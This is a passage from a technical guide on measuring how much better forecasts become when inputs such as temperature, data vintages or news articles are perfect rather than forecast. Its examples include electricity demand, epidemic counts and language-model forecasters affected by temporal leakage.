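One study tested models on 2018 and 2019 without temperature, with the actual temperature and with a predicted temperature. The actual temperature improved the forecasts significantly at every horizon, but the predicted temperature did so only at the shorter ones. Someone who ran only the perfect-input test would have recommended using temperature six months ahead, when nobody can forecast it well enough to help.

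### What can stand in for the truth

Nobody measures the temperature at every customer's home, so the "actual" temperature is always an approximation. It may come from a weather station, often at an airport outside the city, or from a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather made by running a weather model over old observations. A reanalysis covers every place and hour, but it averages over grid cells that can be tens of kilometres wide. Bashiri Behmiri and colleagues used the average temperature of Rome and Milan for all of Italy.

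Errors in the stand-in increase the error of the perfect-input run, so the measured input gap is too small. In the town from the previous section, the true gap is 7.2 MW² and the weather forecast is typically off by 1.34 °C. Suppose the analyst replaces the forecast with readings from a station whose temperature differs from the town's by an independent random error.

| Typical error of the station (°C) | Gap if the model uses the reading directly (MW²) | Gap if the analyst refits the model on both the reading and the weather forecast (MW²) |
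|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1.34 | 0 | 3.6 |

If a weather station's readings are as far off as the weather forecast, using them as the perfect values makes better weather forecasts look worthless. Refitting recovers part of the gap, because the weather forecast helps correct the station's errors, but it cannot recover all of it.

An analyst can estimate the size of this error by comparing two stand-ins. If two stations have independent errors of the same size, the average squared difference between them is twice the average squared error of each, so a typical difference of 1.4 °C means each station is off by about 1 °C. This check fails when the two share errors. For example, a reanalysis and a forecast from the same weather model may misplace a sea breeze in the same way, and comparing them will then make the forecast look more accurate than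 it is.

A series can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. For example, an analyst might want to give a model of Dutch electricity prices the actual solar output. Between 20 September and 7 October 2026, Dutch solar output averaged 0.1 percent of capacity on the European platform, but 10.7 percent in the national estimate. Genov and colleagues explain that the platform's series covers only what the grid operator meters itself, about 1 percent of the country's panels. The platform's demand series has the same problem. At midday on a sunny day it shows about 6 GW, while total consumption is about 17 GW, because rooftop panels have already met much of the demand.

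### First-published and revised figures

Statisticians revise economic statistics for years after first publishing them. In early 1995, official figures showed UK expenditure growing 0.9 percent a year during the first half of the 1990s. By September 1998, they had raised that figure to 1.4 percent. A model that projects recent growth into the second half of the decade would have forecast 0.9 percent in 1995, but it forecasts 1.4 percent when rerun on the 1998 data. The extra half a percentage point comes from revisions that no forecaster could have seen in 1995.

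Using revised data can make forecasts much more accurate. Cole found in 1969 that certain types of forecast had twice the error when they used preliminary instead of revised data. Diebold and Rudebusch reported in 1991 that the US index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much less accurately in real time than after revision. Later work found that the indicators do help in real time, but that every method improved considerably with revised data.

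Accuracy measured on final figures therefore overstates what a forecaster could have achieved. That accuracy is still a valid perfect-input result, as long as the analyst labels it as one and also makes an operational run on the figures available at each forecast origin. If both runs use final figures, the input gap leaves out the accuracy lost by using preliminary data. Archives such as ALFRED, kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, store every dated version, or vintage, of a statistic, so analysts can make the operational run.

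*Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (2020) ranks such tests by realism. The least realistic test fits the model once to the whole final data set, including the period it will forecast. A more realistic test refits the model at each forecast origin, using only earlier periods but still with final figures. A still more realistic test uses the data vintages available at the time. Even then, the analyst has the advantage of modern models and methods, so the paper treats only forecasts recorded at the time as fully credible. It uses the term "pseudo real time" for tests on vintages, whereas *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses it for tests on the latest figures, so readers can't tell from the term alone which data a test used.

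Vintages also complicate fitting the model. Within a vintage, the old figures have been revised many times and the newest not at all, so the model learns from heavily revised data but starts its forecast from unrevised data. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to fit the model to early estimates too, so that it learns from data as rough as the data it will use.

Epidemic data change within days. Suppose that clinics see 1,000 patients with a disease every day, and that health authorities have received 40 percent of the records after one day, 70 percent after two, 90 percent after three and all of them after four. The counts for the last four days are then 1,000, 900, 700 and 400, so a forecaster sees cases falling sharply even though the final data will show no change.

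Delays also shorten the warning an indicator gives. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* gives the example of an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of the quantity it predicts but takes a week to reach the surveillance system. It gives two weeks' warning on finalised data but only one week's in practice.

*Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* openly makes its comparison with idealised inputs. Its models forecast hospital admissions in the United States from data downloaded on 26 July 2022, a month after the last day they had to forecast, as if the final figures had been available in real time. To also test the models on the data available at the time, an analyst needs to know when each figure was published. The COVIDcast database, described in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, stores both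 the date of the events and the date of publication for every observation. A forecaster can also try to predict the revisions. The system in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* learns from past revisions how much a preliminary count is likely to change, and gives a probability distribution for its final value.

The target needs a fixed version too. Genov and colleagues save the actual wind, solar and demand figures when they are first complete and recheck them for three days. They rescore a day only if the figures have changed by more than 0.5 percent of the day's energy.

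### Inputs that contain the target

Some inputs are partly caused by the target. Suppose the town's analyst adds the actual evening price of electricity to the perfect-input run. High demand raises the price, so the price carries information about the noise in demand. If the price, converted to megawatts, equals demand plus an independent disturbance with a variance of 4, and everything is normally distributed, the expected squared error falls from 16 to 3.2. A price forecast made the day before could not reduce the error this much, because it would contain no information about the next day's noise.

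To test whether the target affects an input, the analyst can list days on which something unrelated to the input suddenly changed the target. When the target is demand, one example is the unplanned shutdown of a large factory. On those days the temperature should differ from its own forecast no more than usual, but the price will have been lower than forecast, which shows that demand affects it.

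Other inputs are forecasts of the target. European grid operators publish an estimate of the next day's demand each morning. A forecaster may use it, since it comes out before the noon deadline for the day-ahead power auction, but it changes what the benchmark measures. The estimate already includes a weather forecast, so adding the measured temperature may seem to help only a little. If the analyst replaces the estimate with its "actual value", the model receives the demand it is supposed to predict.

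An input is itself a forecast of the target if, without its supplier's errors, it would equal the target or a rescaled copy of it. The analyst should remove such an input from both runs or keep it as published in both. Genov and colleagues let their price models use the operators' demand estimate but have withheld it from their demand models since mid-October 2026. They enter the estimate in the contest as a competitor instead, and the best single AI models have 4 to 6 percent more error than it does.

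Publication times need the same scrutiny. Several studies of price forecasting have used the operators' day-ahead wind and solar forecasts as inputs, but those forecasts are due by 18:00, six hours after the auction closes, so no bidder could have used them.

Leakage can also enter when the analyst prepares the data. Many models work with demand relative to its average, and an analyst can easily compute that average over the whole data set, including the days to be forecast. Suppose a new factory adds 5 MW to the town's demand in the test month. A forecast without leakage that misses the factory has 25 MW² of extra squared error, more than the perfect-input run's total of 16 MW². If the analyst subtracts the test month's own average before running the model and adds it back afterwards, most of that extra error disappears, even though nobody knew about the factory.

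To find such leaks, the analyst can multiply every demand value after the forecast origin by ten, leave the measured temperatures alone, recompute all the inputs from the raw data and rerun the model. The forecasts should not change. This test also detects whether a model uses the target's own future values.

### Language models that read the news

Some forecasting systems give a language model news articles from a search engine as inputs and ask it about future events, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month. Researchers often test these systems on questions whose answers are already known, so information from after the forecast date can enter through the articles, the choice of questions or the model itself. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls it parametric leakage when a model absorbed the test data during training, and cleaning the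 articles does not prevent this.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how this happens. Search engines let users limit results to pages published before a certain date, but site owners update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines next to old articles. The ranking of results also reflects later events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

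Questions can also give away answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and that the question already has an answer can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one earlier data set, and at least 10 percent in another, could be answered without forecasting for similar reasons.

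They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, and searching an archive of dated pages instead of the live web. They also advise against relying on a developer's stated training cutoff, since the training data sometimes includes later events. The model's release date is a safer limit. Deleting articles that contain later information helps, but the original version of a deleted article may have pointed to the wrong answer, so deleting it can still make the forecaster look too good.

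El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for pages on 393 past questions, limiting results to dates before each question opened. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41 percent a page gave the answer outright. For 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 that had such an answer page, they then varied which pages the model gpt-oss-120b received.

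| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with at least a weak hint of the outcome | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Pages with a strong hint or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that give the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, so the clean pages barely helped, and nearly all of the apparent skill came from leakage. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times. The score of 0.108 is not a bound on what better searching could achieve, because a page that reports the outcome gives the forecaster the answer. For news, a perfect input would be everything relevant that was public at the forecast origin.

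Starting on 14 September 2026, *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) ran searches on 150 open prediction-market questions through four commercial search services every two days and saved the results. Once the outcomes were known, it repeated the searches for 60 of the questions with date filters. Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score improved from 0.224 with the saved results to 0.137 with filtered results from Tavily and 0.080 with those from Exa. The improvement to 0.194 with a third service, Serper, was not statistically significant.

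Articles saved before the event improved Gemini's score in this experiment from 0.300 to 0.218 over all the settled questions, while the market price scored 0.176. One possible reason for the contrast with El Lahib and colleagues is that their clean pages date from before each question opened, whereas Tao and colleagues kept collecting articles until shortly before the event. The choice of search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of four models.

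Tao and colleagues used a language model to find out why the forecasting models sometimes did much worse than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public facts that the search had missed as to facts that the forecasting models had misread. This suggests that the input gap is large, but the language model knew the outcomes, and hindsight can make a missing fact look more decisive than it was.

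Experiments that vary the date of the articles give conflicting results on how much it matters. In *Hindcast* (2026), Ye, Dineen and colleagues let models search a frozen archive of Reddit and moved the cutoff date for posts from 25 to 100 percent of the way through each market's life. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 61.0 to 63.4 percent, and another model's hardly changed. Tao and colleagues also found that scores stayed roughly flat as events approached. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, forecasts generally improved closer to the outcome.

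The archive lowered the Brier score of eight of the nine models that Ye and colleagues tested. Their choice of questions probably exaggerates this benefit, because they kept only those for which an automated judge, told the outcome, rated the archive's evidence as strong. The archive made forecasts worse on questions about which song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs never reach number one, so models without articles usually answered no and were right, whereas models with articles treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would.

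Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found similar variation between subjects. They asked four models 150 questions, 25 in each of six subjects, with and without up to ten news extracts dated before the question. With news, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40 to 68 percent, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment fell from 68 to 40 percent. Each change amounts to seven questions. In one case the extracts led a model to confuse MATS, an academic programme, with the Mid-America Trucking Show. Karkar and Chopra removed the late articles they noticed, but some of the gains may still be leakage because they searched with Exa, whose date filter let through the most leakage in the test by Tao and colleagues.

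Checking each article helps but takes a lot of work. Experts who reviewed 500 cases for *LEAF* (2026) found later information in 43 of them when relying on the articles' stated dates, and in 8 after an automated date check. Five of those eight concerned electricity, where an outlook filed one day may quote the next morning's schedule. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs its checker to flag any article dated less than two days before a market closes, and any earlier article that already reports the result.

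A model's training data is harder to check for leaked answers. Researchers commonly compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends, and suspect leakage if it does better on the older ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only questions that came after their training data. Four of the five looked contaminated, although none could have seen the answers. A model knows more about the period just after its training ends than about later periods, so it does better on the older questions even without leakage.

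Zhang and Stadie also show that even partial leakage can greatly improve a forecast's score. If a forecast made without leaked information gives 50 percent to an event that then happens, its Brier score is 0.25. If partial leakage raises the forecast to 75 percent, the score falls to 0.0625, so moving halfway to certainty gives three quarters of the improvement that full leakage would. To measure leakage, they propose comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before the questions, or looking for a sudden jump in error where the training data ends.

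### Declaring what "perfect" means

Readers can interpret an input gap only if the analyst states which values were treated as perfect. The table lists what to state, with example entries for the town.

| What to declare | Example |
|---|---|
| Which inputs the analyst replaced and which stayed as forecasts | Temperature replaced; cloud cover kept as forecast |
| The source, place and unit of each actual value | Hourly air temperature in °C at the airport, 6 km from the centre |
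| The likely error of that source, and how the analyst estimated it | 0.5 °C, from a comparison with a second station |
| The version of past data in each run | Demand as published at the forecast origin, in both runs |
| The definition and version of the target | Total consumption, including rooftop solar, saved three days after delivery |
| When each operational input became available | Weather bulletin at 17:00, forecast origin at 18:00 |
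| Any input that is a forecast of the target | Operator's demand estimate removed from both runs |
| The results of the leakage tests | Forecasts unchanged after multiplying later demand by ten; temperature errors normal on the days of two factory shutdowns |
| For news articles: how the analyst collected them, chose the questions and ruled out training on the answers | Search results saved before each origin; questions chosen without regard to the outcome; model released before the first question opened |

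## Running the comparison: training data, test data and the size of the gap

After specifying which values count as perfect, the analyst can start the three runs. The size of the gap between them depends on several choices, above all whether the model was trained on measured or forecast inputs.

### The order of work

The analyst first sets the forecast origins and horizons to match how the company works. Li tested load models for three supply areas of a US utility by simulating a forecast made every morning. Each forecast used load readings up to 6 a.m. and covered the next 42 hours, but Li scored only the final 24, which make up the following day. Li repeated this for each day from 2015 through 2018, using the temperature forecasts issued at 7 a.m. With forecasts issued at noon, the gap would probably have been smaller.

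Every run has to cover the same cases. Archives of weather forecasts have gaps, and if an analyst drops the affected days from the operational run alone, the runs will average over different days. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) excludes forecast origins with missing weather forecasts for every method it compares. At an 18-hour horizon, this removed 48 origins from one group of buildings and 180 from another. Li instead filled the gaps, less than 1 percent of the hours, with forecasts made two days ahead or, if those were also missing, with the measured temperature. For any hour filled with a measured temperature, the operational run is a perfect-input run. The longest such stretch, 11 days in June 2014, did no harm because it fell in the period Li used for fitting, but in a test period it would have made the gap between the runs look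 smaller.

For each origin, the operational and perfect-input runs should differ only in the input. Spoek and colleagues gave both runs the same heat-load histories, starting times and targets, and took the temperatures for each midnight forecast from the weather model's run of the previous noon. The no-input baseline needs its own fit, because a model that learned to rely on temperature will forecast poorly if the analyst blanks the temperature out. Ludwig, Arora and Taylor (2022), in *Probabilistic Load Forecasting Using Post-Processed Weather Ensemble Predictions*, forecast Great Britain's midday electricity demand one to six days ahead for every day of 2017. They estimated the model without weather separately, from 47 candidate predictors instead of 53.

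The analyst then subtracts one run's error from the other's in each case and averages the differences. This pairing leaves the average gap unchanged but makes it much easier to distinguish from chance. In the town whose demand is 100 + 2X + noise, the same noise affects both runs on a given evening, so it partly cancels in the difference. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the standard error of the 7.2 MW² gap over 100 independent evenings is 2.4 with pairing and 4.0 without. An analyst who tested the operational and perfect-input runs on different evenings would need nearly three times as many evenings for the same precision.

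When forecasts are issued more often than once per horizon, they overlap, and one target hour can have many forecasts. Spoek and colleagues keep only the latest forecast for each hour. That suits an operator who always uses the newest forecast, but it leaves out the longer horizons. To see how the gap grows with the horizon, an analyst has to keep all the forecasts and average the results separately for each horizon.

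In the British study, the perfect-input error (MAPE) hardly changed with the horizon, from 4.53 percent one day ahead to 4.42 percent six days ahead. With the best version of the weather forecasts, the error rose from 5.01 to 5.30 percent over the same horizons. The input gap therefore nearly doubled, from 0.48 to 0.88 percentage points, which an average over all six horizons would not show.

Seasonal comparisons depend on the unit of error. For the Munich heating network, Chronos-2's CRPS was 86 kW in the coldest week of 2024 and 24 kW in the hottest, but its error as a percentage of demand was lowest in the winter week. An annual average in kilowatts therefore mostly reflects the cold months.

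The analyst should select extreme cases by something known at the forecast origin, not by the outcome. If the town scores only the evenings when demand exceeded 110 MW, the noise on those evenings was mostly positive, so even the ideal forecast looks too low and a model that habitually exaggerates looks better than it is. Li avoided this by defining weather-sensitive hours as those with a *forecast* temperature below 55 °F (13 °C) or above 70 °F (21 °C), since demand responds strongly to temperature outside that range.

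The gap also depends on the years tested. At Li's utility, the average error of day-ahead temperature forecasts for one area fell from 2.48 °F in 2013 to 1.90 °F in 2018, so a gap measured on the early years would overstate how much better weather forecasts could still help.

### Fitting on measured or on forecast inputs

In the town's original weather forecast, the actual temperature was the forecast plus an unforeseen part. Suppose instead that the forecast equals the truth plus an independent error with a variance of 1.8. A model trained on measured temperatures adds 2 MW per degree, and its expected squared error is again 23.2.

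As the section on bounds showed, a forecast with this kind of error exaggerates, and the town should scale it down. Refitting the model to past forecasts instead of past measurements does this automatically. Least squares then gives a slope of 2 × 9/10.8 = 1.67 MW per degree, where 9 and 10.8 are the variances of the true and the forecast temperature, and the expected squared error falls to 22.0. Statisticians call this shrinking of the slope attenuation.

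The analyst can fit the model on measured or forecast temperatures and test it on either, which makes four combinations. The table gives the expected squared error of each in MW².

| | Tested on measured temperature | Tested on forecast temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on measured temperature (2 MW per degree) | 16.0 | 23.2 |
| Fitted on forecast temperature (1.67 MW per degree) | 17.0 | 22.0 |

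In the perfect-input run, most studies fit and test the model on measured temperatures. This shows how well the model captures the link between weather and demand.

Fitting on measurements and testing on forecasts shows what happens when a company feeds weather forecasts to a model built on weather records. Li used this setup for operational runs, as did Ludwig and colleagues. Li's reason was that noise in the temperature forecasts would bias the fitted parameters. The noise does shrink the fitted slope, which is a problem when estimating how much one degree changes demand. But the smaller slope is the right one for predicting demand when only a temperature forecast is available.

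Fitting and testing on forecasts shows what a company can achieve if it has an archive of old forecasts and adapts its model to them. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024) takes this approach to French national demand. It uses Météo-France forecasts for 32 stations in both the training years (2018 to 2022) and the test period. The resulting error is realistic, but a run like this cannot measure an input gap by itself.

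Fitting a model on forecasts and testing it on measurements shows only what would happen if the weather service's forecasts suddenly became perfect and nobody refitted the model. The town's model would have an error of 17.0, and reaching 16.0 would require returning its slope to 2.

The table contains three possible gaps. The usual one, along the top row, is 7.2. The gap between the two runs that each use the right slope is 22.0 − 16.0 = 6.0, and it comes from information the weather forecast lacks. The remaining 1.2 of the top-row gap comes from a fitting fault. Along the bottom row the gap is only 5.0, because there the perfect-input run has the wrong slope.

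The fitting fault grows with the horizon, because weather forecasts get worse.

| Variance of the forecast error | Error with slope 2 | Refitted slope | Error with refitted slope | Share of the apparent gap due to fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 23.2 | 1.67 | 22.0 | 1/6 |
| 4.5 | 34.0 | 1.33 | 28.0 | 1/3 |
| 9.0 | 52.0 | 1.00 | 34.0 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the model fitted on measurements is no better than one without any temperature. Even a forecast this poor is useful, though, because using it with the refitted slope removes a third of the baseline's error of 52.

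To check a model for this fault, the analyst can regress the measured temperature on the forecast temperature. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean that the forecast does not exaggerate and that a linear demand model needs no refitting. In the example the slope is 0.83.

The choice of fitting data also affects which model looks best. Li compared 100 versions of a regression model that differed in how many past hours and days of temperature they used. With measured temperatures, the best versions for the three areas used the previous 6, 10 and 11 hours. With forecast temperatures, they used 1, 3 and 1. Each extra hour adds information about how warm the buildings are but also adds that hour's forecast error, and beyond a few hours the errors outweigh the information. In the first area, the six-hour version had an error of 4.095 percent on measured temperatures and 6.147 percent on forecast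 ones. The one-hour version had an error of 5.983 percent on forecast temperatures, so a small part of the gap came from choosing the model using measured temperatures.

Li made this choice on data from 2015 and 2016 and tested it on data from 2017 and 2018. Choosing by the operational error reduced the error in the test years by 1.8 percent in the first area and 6.3 percent in the second, but raised it by 0.8 percent in the third. The method helped on average, but it can't be relied on to help in a particular area.

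### Splitting the fit in two

Many companies have decades of weather records but only a few years of archived forecasts. Fay and Ringwood (2010), in *On the Influence of Weather Forecast Errors in Short-Term Load Forecasting Models*, proposed training models on the records and using the forecasts to decide how to combine them. They trained four neural networks to predict Irish electricity demand on winter weekdays. One used measured temperature, one used measured wind and cloud, one used only past demand, and one used all of these inputs. They then averaged the four predictions, with weights based on the size of the networks' errors and how strongly those errors were correlated. They estimated the weights using forecast weather, most of which they simulated because they had few real forecasts.

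With measured weather, the network using temperature and the one using all the inputs were the best of the four. With forecast weather, the network using only past demand was best, with an error of 2.27 percent, because weather errors cannot affect it. The weighted average of the networks' forecasts had an error of 2.15 percent. The average did considerably worse when Fay and Ringwood estimated the weights on measured weather and then applied them to forecast weather, because the weights on the weather networks were still set for perfect inputs.

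One study estimated that weather forecast errors made load forecasts about 1 percent worse, whereas earlier estimates for other systems attributed between 17 and 60 percent of load forecast errors to the weather forecast. Part of this range probably comes from differences in climate and in how many homes heat with electricity. Part could also come from how the models were fitted, since weather forecast errors will account for more of the load forecast error if a model relies too heavily on its weather inputs.

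Some recent AI forecasting models do not need to be fitted to each new case. The user gives them the recent history of the target and the inputs, and they infer the relationship from that history, which serves as the training data. In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested how input quality affects five such models. They generated artificial series in which an input and the target follow the same hidden process, so knowing the input's next eight values helps to forecast the target. Then they replaced the input's history, its future values, or both with an unrelated series that had the same statistical character. The table gives the mean absolute error for three of the five models and for a conventional statistical model fitted to each history.

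| Model | No input | Clean input | Unrelated series throughout | Unrelated series in the future only | Unrelated series in the history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.802 | 0.589 | 0.800 | 1.259 | 0.808 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.797 | 0.580 | 0.796 | 1.271 | 0.792 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.802 | 0.694 | 0.801 | 0.865 | 0.801 |
| Fitted state-space model | 0.791 | 0.582 | 0.794 | 1.238 | 0.797 |

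The models ignored the input when it was unrelated throughout, and did about as well as without it. When it was clean in the history but unrelated in the future, they relied on it and did far worse than with no input. For Chronos-2, the future values were identical in both cases, so the difference of 0.459 comes entirely from how the history led the model to use the input. That difference is about two thirds of the apparent gap measured from the clean run.

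The statistical model failed in much the same way, so any method risks this if it learns how much weight to give an input from cleaner data than it will receive. CITRAS-FM lost little accuracy because it uses the input less, as its weaker result with clean values shows. A weather forecast is never pure noise, so real losses should be much smaller than in this experiment, but the remedy is still to include old forecasts in the history. Spoek and colleagues did this for Munich, giving the models both the measured and the forecast temperatures of past days as examples of how the two differ.

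Replacing an input in both the history and the future tests how much the choice of data source matters. For a Dutch university building, *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) replaces station measurements first with a reanalysis and then with archived data from the European weather model. The error changed by at most 0.85 percent, so the choice among these three weather sources matters little for that model. The test doesn't show how much the forecast depends on weather, because all three versions include weather. It also doesn't measure an input gap, because the study didn't reconstruct the weather forecast available at each origin.

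If a model learned its uncertainty from measured inputs, its intervals will also be too narrow when it receives a single forecast of the input, because they cover only the error that remains when the input is known. Choi and colleagues had each of the five models forecast an input, such as air temperature, and then gave the median of that forecast back to the same model as if it were known. The probability forecasts got worse in all 15 combinations of model and task. For electricity demand, the share of outcomes inside Chronos-2's 80 percent intervals fell from 69 to 46 percent. Giving the model 100 possible temperature paths and pooling the results brought the share back to 66 percent.

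Giving the model the full range of possible temperatures can also improve its single-number forecast when demand does not change linearly with temperature. Suppose another town uses 2 MW more for every degree above or below a comfortable temperature. The weather service forecasts exactly that temperature, with a normally distributed error of variance 1.8. A model that treats the forecast as certain adds nothing for heating or cooling, but the town will need 2.1 MW for it on average.

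### Perfect prognosis and model output statistics

Meteorologists have long faced the same choice of training data. A numerical weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere on a grid, and forecasters need statistical equations to turn that prediction into, say, the temperature at one airport.

In perfect prognosis, or perfect prog, forecasters fit the equation to observed values of both the predictors and the local temperature, then feed it the weather model's output. According to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry *Perfect prognostic*, the method gets its name because it treats that output as if it were perfect. In the other method, model output statistics (MOS), forecasters fit the equation to the weather model's own past forecasts. In the demand example, perfect prog corresponds to the slope of 2 and MOS to the slope of 1.67.

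In *Utilizing Reanalysis Data in MOS or Perfect Prog*, Marzban, Sandgathe and Kalnay compared MOS and perfect prog mathematically in a regression framework and concluded that MOS should have the lower mean squared error and bias. MOS corrects a weather model that is always too cold, and it moves uncertain forecasts towards the average. Perfect prog does neither, because it isn't trained on the model's errors.

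MOS, however, needs an archive of forecasts for every horizon and a separate equation for each, and the equations go out of date when the weather service improves its model. Suppose the error variance of the town's temperature forecast falls from 1.8 to 0.9. The expected squared error is then 19.5 with the old MOS slope of 1.67 and 19.6 with the perfect-prog slope, so MOS has lost nearly all its advantage. If the variance falls to 0.45, the errors are 18.3 for MOS and 17.8 for perfect prog. MOS has to be refitted to get the full benefit of a better weather model, which a perfect-prog equation gets automatically. Weather services therefore sometimes rerun one fixed version of their model over many past years to give users a long, consistent archive to fit on.

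A third method fits the two steps separately. In *More on MOS, Perfect Prog, and More*, by Marzban, Kalnay and Sandgathe, the first equation predicts the reanalysis (the reconstructed past weather) from the weather model's forecast, and the second predicts the local observation from the reanalysis. For the town, this means multiplying the forecast departure from normal by 0.83 and then adding 2 MW per degree, which matches the refitted slope of 1.67. The demand equation can then use decades of records, and only the small correction needs the archive of forecasts. MOS can still do better when the forecast contains information about the target that the reanalysis variable does not.

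Ludwig and colleagues did something similar for British demand. Their weather input was an ensemble, a set of about 50 runs of the weather model with slightly different starting conditions, giving a range of possible temperatures, winds and cloud amounts. They first corrected the ensemble's bias and spread using the previous 30 days of forecasts and actual weather. Because this correction treats each variable and each day separately, they then reordered the values to restore realistic combinations, such as which winds go with which temperatures. They left the demand model, which was fitted on actual weather, unchanged.

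| Weather input | Error one day ahead (MAPE) | Error six days ahead (MAPE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.71% | 6.87% |
| Ensemble as issued | 5.49% | 5.32% |
| Ensemble corrected | 5.40% | 5.42% |
| Ensemble corrected and reordered | 5.01% | 5.30% |
| Actual weather | 4.53% | 4.42% |

One day ahead, the two steps together halved the input gap, from 0.96 to 0.48 percentage points, and most of the improvement came from the reordering. Six days ahead, they barely reduced it. An analyst who compared only the ensemble as issued with the actual weather would have attributed twice as much of the day-ahead error to the weather service as was warranted. Oddly, the ensemble as issued gave a slightly better demand forecast at six days than at one, which may be another sign that the day-ahead ensemble needed correcting.

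### Gap, ratio and share captured

In the town with the original weather forecast, the error is 52 for the baseline, 23.2 for the operational run and 16 for the perfect-input run.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Input gap | operational − perfect-input | 7.2 MW² |
| Ratio | operational / perfect-input | 1.45 |
| Share captured | (baseline − operational) / (baseline − perfect-input) | 80% |

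The input gap has the same units as the error, which makes it the best basis for deciding whether better inputs are worth paying for. But it can't be compared between a town and a country, and a model that uses its input poorly can have a small gap.

The ratio allows comparisons across sizes. For Li's first area, the version with six hours of temperature has a ratio of 6.147/4.095 = 1.50. The ratio misleads when the remaining error changes. If the town learns to account for cloud and its noise variance falls from 16 to 6, the gap stays at 7.2 but the ratio rises from 1.45 to 2.2, so the forecast looks worse even though it has improved.

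The share captured shows how much of the input's potential value the company already gets. For British demand forecasts one day ahead, the ensemble as issued captured 56 percent of the possible improvement, and the corrected and reordered ensemble captured 78 percent. Calculating the share requires a good no-input baseline, since a poor one makes every weather forecast look nearly perfect. The share also becomes unstable when the input hardly matters, because the possible improvement, which is the denominator, is then close to zero.

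The share is meaningless if the perfect-input run is worse than the baseline. Suppose the baseline's error is 10, the perfect-input run's 11 and the operational run's 12. The formula gives (10 − 12)/(10 − 11) = 200 percent, although both runs with the input were worse than the baseline. Neupane's forecasts for homes in Erbil also got worse with the recorded weather. Neupane planned to separate the days with plausible temperatures from the suspect ones, but only one day per home passed the check, leaving 38 forecasts per model to compare with 12,730. When the perfect values are in doubt, the analyst should report the three errors without the share.

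The size of the reported gap also depends on how a paper defines skill. Ludwig and colleagues report that their best inputs improved accuracy by up to 40 percent over using no weather data. Their CRPS scores match that figure if one divides the baseline's score by the forecast's and subtracts 1. Skill as defined here is the proportion of the baseline's error that the forecast removes, which is 29 percent for the same scores.

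### Testing the difference

A gap measured on a limited number of days may be due to chance. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which works on the paired differences. For each case t, let d(t) be the loss of one forecast minus the loss of the other, where the loss can be the squared error, the absolute error or the CRPS. With T cases, the test statistic is

DM = mean of d / √(V/T)

where V is the variance of d if the cases are independent. If the two forecasts are equally good and there are many cases, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5 percent level. For the town over 100 evenings, the statistic is 7.2/2.4 = 3.0.

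A confidence interval for the gap is more useful here than a test of whether the gap is zero, because hardly anyone doubts that perfect temperatures would improve a demand forecast. The town's 95 percent interval runs from 2.5 to 11.9 MW². Its lower end is about a third of the estimate, which would matter to a company deciding what to pay a weather service.

Overlapping horizons make the cases dependent. If the town issues a three-day forecast every day, each forecast shares two days of unforeseen weather with the next, so one bad spell affects several cases. The test corrects for this by adding to V twice the covariance between d(t) and its value in each earlier case whose forecast overlaps, which for a three-day horizon means the previous two cases. If the correlations with those two cases are 0.5 and 0.25, V becomes 2.5 times as large and the statistic falls from 3.0 to 1.9, just short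 of significance. With long horizons and short records, the estimate of V itself becomes unreliable and can be negative.

Hourly data have the same problem within each day. Li noticed, as did Fay and Ringwood, that the forecast temperature stays above or below the actual one for many hours at a time, so 2,400 hourly errors from 100 days provide far less evidence than 2,400 independent ones. A simple remedy is to average the loss over each day and test the daily averages. For their full-year results, Spoek and colleagues instead drew random seven-day blocks of forecasts 10,000 times, using the same blocks for every model, and recalculated the errors each time. Chronos-2's mean absolute error for 2024 was 85.4 kW, with an interval from 75.9 to 95.6 kW. That interval is wider than the whole input gap in their weather test, but this does not make the gap uncertain, because cold weeks raise the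 error of both runs together. Measuring the gap's uncertainty requires an interval for the paired difference.

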